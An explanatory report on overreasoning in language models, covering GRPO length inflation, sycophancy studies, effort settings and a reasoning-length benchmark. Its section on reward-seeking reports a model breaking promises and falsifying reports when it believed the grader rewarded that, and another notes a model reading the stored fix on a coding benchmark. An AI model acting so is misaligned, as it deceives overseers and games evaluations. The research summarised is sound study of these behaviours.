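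The division by length could still have contributed indirectly to the growth on solved questions. Wu and colleagues used standard GRPO, so their model could have learned to write long wrong answers to hard questions and then started writing longer answers to easy ones too. Repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO would show how much of the growth remains.

### Cutting off the longest correct answers

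Wu and colleagues developed a fix that acts only on questions the model already solves. It works on groups in which every answer is right. If μ is the average length of the answers in the group and σ is the standard deviation of their lengths, the cutoff is

T = μ + 3σ.

If an answer is at least 32 tokens longer than T, the method cuts it to T tokens and checks it again. The cut usually removes the final result, so the reward drops from 1 to 0. The group now contains a wrong answer, which gives the model something to learn from.

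Wu and colleagues used groups of 32 answers. If the method cuts one answer and its reward drops to 0, that answer's advantage is about −5.6, while each of the others has an advantage of about +0.2. The penalty is this large because of the division by the standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues want to remove. The penalty's size may help explain how the method could affect training although it cut fewer than 0.5% of the answers.

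Wu and colleagues tested the method on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model twice, once with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer and once with about 8,000. In the tests, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows accuracy and average answer length on AIME 2024.

| Model size | Before training | Trained with 4,000-token limit | Trained with 8,000-token limit |
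|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

The smallest model used 78% fewer tokens with the stricter limit and solved many more problems. Cutting off long answers accounts for only about a sixth of the fall from 15,498 tokens to 5,151, and for hardly any of the gain in accuracy. Without that step, and with everything else the same, the smallest model trained with the 8,000-token limit averaged 6,879 tokens and got 51.5% right.

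The length limit probably accounts for much of the rest. These models were writing well over 10,000 tokens on hard problems, and an answer that hits the limit before reaching a result gets no reward. Training under the limit therefore rewards models for finishing sooner on every question, easy or hard. The higher accuracy came mainly from further training on mathematics.

A later test on Qwen3-4B used a much looser limit of about 32,000 tokens. The model's answers shrank by 58% on MATH500, from 5,197 tokens to 2,203, and by 20% on AIME 2024, from 14,407 to 11,487. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on each. The larger saving on MATH500, the easier test, is expected from a method that acts only on solved questions. However, the researchers didn't repeat this test without the cutoff, so we can't tell how much of the saving the cutoff caused.

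The threshold also has to be lenient. Training collapsed when it was set at one or two standard deviations instead of three. Wu and colleagues suggest that a tighter threshold cuts into reasoning the model needs.

### Credit for checking after the answer

*Dynamic Rollout Editing* proposes another way GRPO could lengthen right answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 500 tokens and then spends another 500 checking the result. If the final answer is right, GRPO encourages all 1,000 tokens equally, including the check. But checking becomes more common only if right answers contain more of it than wrong ones, because GRPO also discourages the checking in wrong answers.

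Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. The right answers repeated their final result more often. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the correct result first appeared.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty, but right answers could still contain more repetition even if the repetition never helped. A model that is going wrong may change its result several times or settle on one only at the end, which leaves less room to repeat it. GRPO would still encourage repetition, because it reinforces whatever right answers have in common, whether or not it helped produce them.

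The researchers then changed the training to discourage the extra checking. For each answer that continued after reaching the correct result, they made a copy that stopped soon after that point. The copy scored 1, the original right answer 0, and wrong answers −1. They also exempted the part shared by both versions from the original's penalty, so the model wouldn't learn to avoid the reasoning that solved the problem.

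*Dynamic Rollout Editing* reports results for three Qwen3 models on three mathematics competitions, a science test and a programming test. The table shows averages over all five.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 → 12,545 | 71.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 → 10,572 | 63.6% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 → 10,979 | 80.8% → 79.8% |

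Reasoning became about a quarter shorter, and most of the text removed had come after the correct result. A simple penalty on length shortened the same models' reasoning by only 2% to 6%. These results show that training can remove much of the extra checking with little loss of accuracy, but not that misplaced credit caused it. A direct reward for stopping early would probably reduce the checking whatever its cause.

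### Answer thrashing

When an answer key is wrong, training can reward an answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from training, a problem about the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but the key listed 48, so training had rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and started again, and it finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In the model's internal activity, it found a signal for 48 that was already active while the model was reading the problem, which suggests that the model had memorized the wrong answer. In a later system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that thrashing also happened with other memorized text, such as variable names in code, so wrong keys were not always the cause. It estimated that thrashing occurred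 in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts. The triangle example illustrates how a reward can produce long, useless reasoning even when there is no user to please, but thrashing is far too rare to explain ordinary overreasoning, and Anthropic didn't see it in normal use of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where longer reasoning helps

Some of the length that answers gain during training is useful. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43% as its answers grew longer. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became more frequent, rising from 1.3 per answer to 13. With reasoning switched on, the original model got 74% right. Qwen3 models of three sizes wrote between 16,000 and 18,000 tokens per answer in that mode.

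Something else the model learned could explain both its longer answers and its higher accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues tested the link by changing its activations. They identified a small part of the activations that differs between the model's two modes, and replaced that part in the trained model with the original model's values while it wrote its answers. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, erasing three quarters of the gain from training, and answers shrank from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Making the opposite change in the original model raised its accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0% and lengthened its answers from 2,700 tokens to 4,500. Replacing an equally large random part of the trained model's activations had almost no effect on its accuracy.

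This is good evidence that much of the gain came from using a longer style of reasoning that the model already had. It also suggests why reinforcement learning would favor that style on hard problems, where it often determines whether the answer is right. But the intervention changed the style of reasoning as well as its length, so it doesn't show that every added token was necessary.

Wu and colleagues also found that shortening answers to hard questions can lower accuracy. With the 4,000-token limit, their largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 7 percentage points, while its accuracy on the easier MATH500 stayed about the same. In another test, they applied the cutoff to every group instead of only those in which all the answers were right. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was then 47.8% instead of 52.2%, and its answers were hardly any shorter.

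GRPO can add more reasoning than even hard problems need. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), models trained with a method that discourages needless length outperformed models trained with GRPO in many settings, while writing less. The researchers suggest that long answers spread the reward over many unimportant tokens, so the model learns less from the steps that matter.

*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) treated easy and hard problems differently during training. Compared with GRPO, its method produced much shorter answers to easy problems without reducing accuracy, and longer, more accurate answers to hard problems. GRPO had therefore left the model reasoning too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

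## Tests of the sycophancy explanation

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can lengthen reasoning even when no user is involved, but sycophancy could still lengthen it further. Most experiments on sycophancy measure whether a model agrees with a user's mistake, and they show little connection between agreement and the length of the reasoning. But overreasoning could also be a way of looking careful, which tests of agreement can't measure.

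### The case for sycophancy

The best argument for the sycophancy explanation is that preference training rewards the answers raters choose, so it could teach a model to look hard-working as well as to be right. Most users can't check a model's work and may take visible effort as a sign of care. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who liked answers that looked comprehensive, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was wrong.

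Reasoning models write their reasoning separately from the answer, often where users can't read it. The sycophancy explanation could still hold, because a habit of looking thorough could carry over from answers to hidden reasoning, much as habits from hard questions seem to carry over to easy ones. For example, a model might solve 2 plus 3 thirteen times in reasoning that nobody will read.

The argument also assumes that people like what a sycophantic model does, and one large experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people each make ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before most decisions, they then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. The instructions made the chatbot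 more sycophantic. In the average conversation, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary one.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and they concern support and flattery, not visible effort. Participants also rated each conversation on its own, whereas raters in preference training compare answers side by side. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings would have no reason to make the chatbot more sycophantic.

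### Three meanings of pleasing

"Pleasing" can refer to three different things a model might do, and each makes a different prediction about reasoning length.

| Meaning | What the model does | What should change the length of its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | Moves its answer towards the user's belief | Whether the user has suggested an answer |
| Impressing the user | Shows effort in order to look careful | Signs of what the user admires, or of whether anyone will read the reasoning |
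| Satisfying the grader | Does what it expects to score well in training | What the model believes the grader rewards |

Pleasing the user can conflict with getting a high score from a rater or an answer-checking program. A user who has added up a bill wrongly may want agreement, while the program rewards only the correct total. A user in a hurry may like a one-line reply that a rater would have marked down as lazy.

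The argument that sycophancy causes overreasoning is mainly about impressing the user. Agreement can't explain the clearest examples, because a user who asks for the sum of 2 and 3 hasn't suggested an answer for the model to agree with. The same is true of the questions in GSM8K-Zero and those with a missing premise.

### Agreement and praise as separate behaviors

If one mechanism produced every kind of sycophancy, evidence about agreement would also be evidence about effort. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and gives 5 as the answer. A model could do either without the other.

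The researchers used sums and simple facts that the models answered correctly when no one suggested an answer. For each behavior, they found a direction in the activations with the averaging method that Fein and colleagues used for length. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model worked on new questions, which should make the behavior more common. If agreement and praise shared a mechanism, increasing one should increase the other. The table shows the average change in percentage points across the layers of each model. The last column gives the largest change in any behavior the researchers weren't trying to alter.

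| Model | Behavior targeted | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with a false claim | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with a false claim | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with a false claim | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two behaviors were largely independent, although changing praise in the Llama model had noticeable side effects. The directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The models therefore had some internal representation of the difference, even when the two kinds of agreement looked the same in their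 outputs.

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only agreement and praise, but note that sycophancy probably includes other behaviors, such as emotional validation. Overreasoning could be one, but their results mean it would need its own evidence. A model that gives in to users and also reasons too long may have two separate faults. Researchers could test the connection by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates long from short reasoning on the same easy questions, then checking whether changing agreement or praise also changes the length.

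Separate directions wouldn't prove that the behaviours have separate origins, though. Preference training could teach a model to agree, to flatter and to look thorough as three distinct habits because raters liked each one. The same caution applies to reward models, some of which favour both length and agreement.

### Whether agreement goes with longer reasoning

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared reasoning length and agreement with the user in five recent models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 462 questions about images, such as what time a clock shows or whether a pathology slide has a certain feature. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user. The user gave the wrong answer in one of five ways: flatly, as a belief, with strong conviction,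 with a claim to authority, or as what most people think.

When the question came with a wrong answer, the share of replies that adopted it ranged from 17% for Gemini 3 Flash to 60% for Mistral Small 4. The length of the reasoning correlated only weakly with whether a reply adopted the wrong answer, and the correlation was positive for some models and kinds of pressure and negative for others.

This counts against a simple link in which models reason longer to agree with the user. Two opposite effects could still cancel out, since a model that agrees immediately will write less, while one that searches for a way to justify the user's answer will write more. Difficult questions could also make a model reason longer and be less confident in its answer.

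The researchers compared only replies written under some pressure, so the correlation doesn't show whether the pressure itself lengthened the reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared prompts with and without pressure, using older models. They used about 6,000 questions, half with a correct answer and half on matters of opinion, such as whether to report a colleague. Some prompts were neutral, some added that the user thought a particular option was right, and some attributed that option to a Stanford professor. The number of sentences and tokens in the reasoning hardly changed when the prompt suggested an answer.

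This evidence is more direct because the question stayed the same and only the suggestion varied. But the models were mostly ordinary chatbots from 2024 or earlier, which reasoned because the prompt told them to. A model trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning might react differently.

The study by Islam and colleagues also raises doubts about whether agreement is always an attempt to please. The flat statement was the most effective form of pressure, with models adopting the wrong answer in an average of 58% of replies, compared with 24% when the user expressed strong conviction. A model that was trying to please would presumably give way more often to a user who cared more. The model may instead treat a flat statement as one of the facts in the question. That would fit the finding by Yao and colleagues that models already defer to claims in the prompt after pretraining, before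 anyone has rewarded them for pleasing people.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether changing the amount of reasoning changes sycophancy, using three models at the lowest and highest reasoning settings available to developers. They sent each model 60 standard opening messages, covering both leanings on 30 decisions, and measured what share of the considerations in its reply supported the user. The share changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction, so more reasoning didn't reliably make these models more or less sycophantic. The experiment doesn't test whether sycophancy makes a model reason more, since the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

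They also sent the messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024, a period in which reasoning models became common. If growing pressure to please users had caused the longer reasoning, one might have expected this kind of sycophancy to grow too. The lack of a trend is weak evidence against that explanation, because developers changed many other things at the same time, and some may have worked specifically on sycophancy.

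### Reasoning towards the user's answer

Agreeing with a user's wrong answer can still produce needless reasoning. Suppose a user buys three apples at $2 each and believes the total is $7. To agree, the model has to account for the extra dollar, and it could do so by inventing a $1 bag fee. The added step would look like careful work, but it would serve only to reach the user's total.

Feng and colleagues looked for reasoning of this kind. They first compared replies with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that each model had answered correctly with a neutral prompt. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it.

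| Model | User's suggestion, without and with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |

Reasoning made all of the six models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet less likely to give up a correct answer, often by a large margin. The comparison is less clear for o3-mini, a reasoning model that may have reasoned without showing it even when the prompt asked for only an answer.

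Some of the remaining switches may be due to chance rather than sycophancy. Llama 3.1 moved to a third option, neither its original answer nor the user's suggestion, in 31% of cases when it reasoned and 4% when it did not. A model whose answers vary this much will sometimes pick the suggested option by accident.

The researchers then examined how three of the models reasoned when they gave the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and the conclusion then jumped to the suggested one. Less often, the reasoning reached the suggested answer through calculation errors or invented facts, like the imaginary bag fee. On matters of opinion, the reasoning usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

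In the inconsistent replies, most of the reasoning was wasted because the answer didn't follow from it. But suggesting an answer barely changed how much the model wrote, so it seems to have redirected or ignored reasoning that it would have written anyway. Models that resisted the suggestion also seldom wrote more to resist it. In most replies where reasoning led the model to a different answer, it neither mentioned the suggestion nor discussed the suggested answer at unusual length.

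Feng and colleagues also tracked the models' internal preference between the two answers. They divided each chain of thought into ten parts and estimated from the activations how strongly the model favored each answer at every stage. Their measure was

ΔL = logit(original answer) − logit(suggested answer),

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A positive ΔL favors the original answer and a negative one favors the suggestion. In replies that reached the suggested answer only when the model reasoned, ΔL moved steadily from the original answer towards the suggestion.

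The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt. The gradual movement supports this, but they had sorted the replies by their final answers, so some movement towards those answers was inevitable. In both conditions with a suggested answer, the models also leaned towards it before they wrote anything, and the reasoning could then strengthen or reverse that leaning.

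Islam and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning determines its answer. They chose questions on which the model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and left the user's claim in place. The sycophantic answers became correct in 79.2% of cases on competition mathematics with diagrams, but in only 31.4% on the pathology questions.

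So the reasoning mattered a good deal on problems that needed a derivation. But the swap may exaggerate its influence, because correct reasoning usually leads up to the correct answer, which the model then only has to repeat. On the pathology questions, the models often kept the user's answer even when given their own correct reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning had mattered less there.

### Whether reasoning is meant to impress

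None of these experiments tests whether a model reasons longer to impress the user. Islam and colleagues had some users claim authority, but those users also supplied a wrong answer, so either could have caused a change in reasoning length. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the professor was not the user. Earlier results from Aggarwal, Tsvilodub and their colleagues show that reasoning length changes when users ask for more or less detail, but the models may just be following instructions. Some models keep reasoning even when the user tells them not to.

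A suitable experiment would ask a model the same easy question in three versions, one from a professor of mathematics, one from a nervous beginner and one from someone who mentions admiring thorough work. A fourth version should include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because irrelevant details can lengthen reasoning by themselves.

A user's expertise is a difficult cue to interpret. An expert might be harder to impress, which would call for more effort, or might need less explanation, which would call for less. Researchers would have to decide in advance which result would count as sycophancy. A user's remark that a question is hard is also evidence that it is hard, so a model that reasons longer after such a remark may be responding to that evidence rather than trying to please the user.

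A better test would be to tell the model in one condition that the user will see every step of its reasoning, and in another that the user will see only the final answer. The question, the user and the need for accuracy would stay the same. If the extra reasoning is meant to impress the user, there should be less of it when the user won't see it. If the amount doesn't change, the extra reasoning is more likely a habit from training, although the model could still have learned that habit because raters liked visible effort. Repeating the test on copies of the model from before and after preference training would help separate these possibilities.

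### Siding with the grader

A model might also learn to seek the approval of whatever grades its answers in training. This is hard to detect, because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves like one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks.

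They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, which described what different authorities prefer. Training on these documents gave a model the belief without any mention of it in the prompt, where the model might have recognized a test. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If G is the grader, U is the user and f is a style of code, the gap is

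R(G prefers f, U prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, U prefers f),

where R is how often the model uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

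They then tested a higher-stakes conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
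|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The method may understate how much a model favors users, which matters for a comparison with sycophancy. The researchers checked it on copies of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the copy trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favored the grader. The problem is smaller for the trend across o3's training, because every stage used the same documents and tests, but that trend comes from a single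 training run.

Højmark and colleagues measured reasoning length only to rule out the possibility that later versions sided with the grader because longer reasoning gave them more chances to recall the documents. Among replies of similar length, the later version still sided with the grader more than the early one did. The study didn't test what makes reasoning longer.

Their results make it more plausible that a model late in this kind of training is writing for the grader than for the user. But a model can overreason without writing for anyone. The researchers point out that a model can learn behavior that earns high rewards without representing the grader. The ways GRPO can lengthen answers are examples, since they require only a reward and a rule for adjusting the model.

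The same method could test overreasoning. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that rewards brief reasoning and users who admire long reasoning, and another copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies would then answer easy questions with no instruction about length. Reasoning length that matched the grader's described preference would suggest reward-seeking, while length that matched the users' would suggest sycophancy. If both copies still wrote hundreds of tokens on questions such as 2 plus 3, habit would be the best explanation, provided that the researchers had first confirmed that both copies remembered the documents.

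## Effort settings in current models

An effort setting lets a user or developer tell a model how much to reason. People who use commercial models usually rely on this setting because most of them can't retrain the model to reason less or use a probe to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine effort settings with models that are meant to reason less on simple requests. In 2026 tests of slightly older models, this worked only partly, because high settings often cost several times as much as low ones on tasks that the models solved at either setting.

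### Anthropic's adaptive thinking

Anthropic calls a model's reasoning "thinking". Some older Claude models required developers to set a thinking budget in tokens. In current models the thinking is adaptive, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains. The model judges how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. It might answer a simple factual question without reasoning, then reason at length about a difficult software bug later in the same conversation.

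The effort setting makes the model more or less ready to reason.

| Effort level | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| low | Keeps reasoning to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks |
| medium | Reasons moderately and may skip it on simple questions |
| high | Reasons on most requests that benefit from it, and deeply on complex ones |
| xhigh | Reasons more readily and more deeply than at high |
| max | Reasons most readily and most deeply, with no constraint on length |

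Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. Claude still reasons about hard enough problems at low effort, and it may not reason on every request even at max effort. Developers who need a firm limit can cap total output, but the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that reasons for too long may run out of room for its answer.

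Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability. It advises against using max routinely, since max costs more than xhigh, often for only a small gain. For the older Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that max could lead to "overthinking" on some less demanding tasks. Anthropic leaves developers to find the right level by testing on their own tasks.

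On Fable 5.2, changing the effort level barely affects the length of the visible reply. Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter or longer replies in the prompt instead. Users of this model therefore have to control overreasoning and wordy answers in different ways, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two.

### OpenAI's settings for GPT-6

OpenAI offers seven effort levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of them. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna default to medium. OpenAI recommends xhigh only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Like Anthropic, it expects its models to adapt within each level, and says they use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

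Developers can no longer turn reasoning off in either company's leading models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests that set effort to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to disable thinking. On Fable 5.2, adaptive thinking is always on, although the model can still skip thinking on a particular request. Developers can still turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which the companies recommend for simple, high-volume work.

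Models can also take too many actions to check their work. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tests its code thoroughly and may run broader tests than a small task requires. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to finish the required checks and repeat them only if something has changed, failed or remains in doubt.

### How models learn their levels

Effort settings with the same name can work in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, list the methods behind several models:

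- OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow a word in its prompt that gives the effort level.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking budget, and the system interrupts the reasoning when it runs out.
- DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained with different penalties on length.
- Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.
- Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a cost for every token.

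Unlike DeepSeek-R1's training, the last three methods take length into account, so how long these newer models reason depends partly on their developers' deliberate choices. Sun and colleagues point out that such training does not guarantee that a higher effort level will do at least as well as a lower one on every task.

### Asking Claude not to think

Users can also steer Claude's reasoning with written instructions. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message to discourage thinking, but warns that this doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, the sentence did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The company recommends lowering the effort level for that message instead.

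This is evidence against the simplest version of the sycophancy explanation, in which a model reasons as much as the user seems to want. The user said plainly that they wanted no reasoning, and the model could have complied by doing less work. Its behaviour fits better with a habit from training, or with training to follow the effort setting. Anthropic inserts the effort level into the prompt, so the model receives two conflicting signals. Fable 5.2 may give more weight to the setting than to the user's sentence.

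The observation has several limits. Anthropic gives no token counts, so the sentence may have shortened the reasoning without stopping it. Anthropic also doesn't describe the questions, and if they were hard, the reasoning may have been useful, since a user who asks for a direct answer presumably still wants a correct one. The model could also have interpreted the sentence as a request about the visible reply. Users see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, so a short reply after long hidden reasoning might look direct to them. Finally, the observation doesn't show where the habit came from, because a model could have learned it in preference training and kept it even with a user who objects.

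Other models respond partly to such requests. Aggarwal and colleagues told three Qwen3 models to give only the answer. On easy questions, their reasoning became 21% to 30% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the unnecessary reasoning remained, however, and the average length was still about 950 to 1,250 tokens. On hard questions, where reasoning was more useful, it became only 5% to 7% shorter.

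### High effort on tasks that low effort can solve

Sun and colleagues tested whether higher effort is wasted on easy tasks. They ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on four test sets. Two contained mathematics and science questions. The other two, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, contained computing tasks in which a model takes many steps, running commands and reading the results.

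For each model, the researchers selected the tasks it had solved at every effort level. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, even though the lowest was enough to solve these tasks. Typical increases on the computing tasks were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. The model reasoned more at each step and took 28.4 steps instead of 14.7. The cost also rose because the model had to reprocess the growing record of its earlier work at every step. Some of the extra steps may have gone into looking for an existing solution. The project files in this test contained the original programmers' fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 75% of tasks at xhigh and 16% at low.

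Higher effort also led to more checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the number of passages about checking its work rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task. On a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on token use than a budget the model uses only when needed. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. For example, a model could use 200 tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one at low effort, then 1,000 and 10,000 at high effort. It would adapt to difficulty at both levels, but high effort would still waste 800 tokens on the easy question.

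Turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a task. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 5.4 steps at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.6 times as much. A little reasoning evidently helped it avoid many unnecessary actions.

The study offers weaker evidence that high effort causes failures. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high. However, the researchers ran each computing task only once per level, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

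They also let the models choose their own effort level after reading the task, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random. The result raises doubts about how well a model can judge in advance how much effort a task needs. Adaptive thinking doesn't depend entirely on that judgement, though, because the model can also adjust as it works.

A simpler method worked better. The researchers started every task at the lowest reasoning level and retried it at the highest only if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest level. Part of the gain in success came from the second attempt, which the comparison runs didn't have. The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, which many users don't have.

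### A score for reasoning the right amount

A model can avoid overreasoning by never reasoning, so a good test also has to include questions that need reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues built OptimalThinkingBench for this purpose in 2025. Its easy part has 1,327 general questions and 133 simple mathematics problems. Its hard part has 550 puzzles, such as mazes and logic problems, and 60 competition mathematics problems. For the hard part, the researchers chose types of tasks on which a small Qwen3 model with reasoning on clearly beat a far larger one with reasoning off.

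On the easy half, a correct answer earns less credit the more reasoning tokens the model uses. The researchers calculate the share of questions a model answers correctly with fewer than t tokens, then average that share over all values of t from 0 to 1,000. This is equivalent to

E = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × max(0, 1 − kᵢ/1000),

where n is the number of questions, cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and kᵢ is the number of reasoning tokens. On the hard half, the score H is ordinary accuracy, with no penalty for length. The combined score is

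F = 2EH / (E + H).

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for failing one half by doing very well on the other.

Suppose a model answers four easy questions.

| Answer | Reasoning tokens | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 200 | 0.8 |
| Right | 1,500 | 0 |
| Wrong | 100 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 75%, but E is only 1.8/4 = 45%. If it also solves 60% of the hard problems, its combined score is

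2 × 0.45 × 0.60 / (0.45 + 0.60) = 51%.

These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, easy half | Easy score (E) | Hard score (H) | Combined score (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6% | 65.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 706 | 71.3% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 0 | 97.4% | 32.1% | 48.3% |
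| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 1,632 | 14.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 0 | 96.7% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95.3% | 9.8% | 17.8% |

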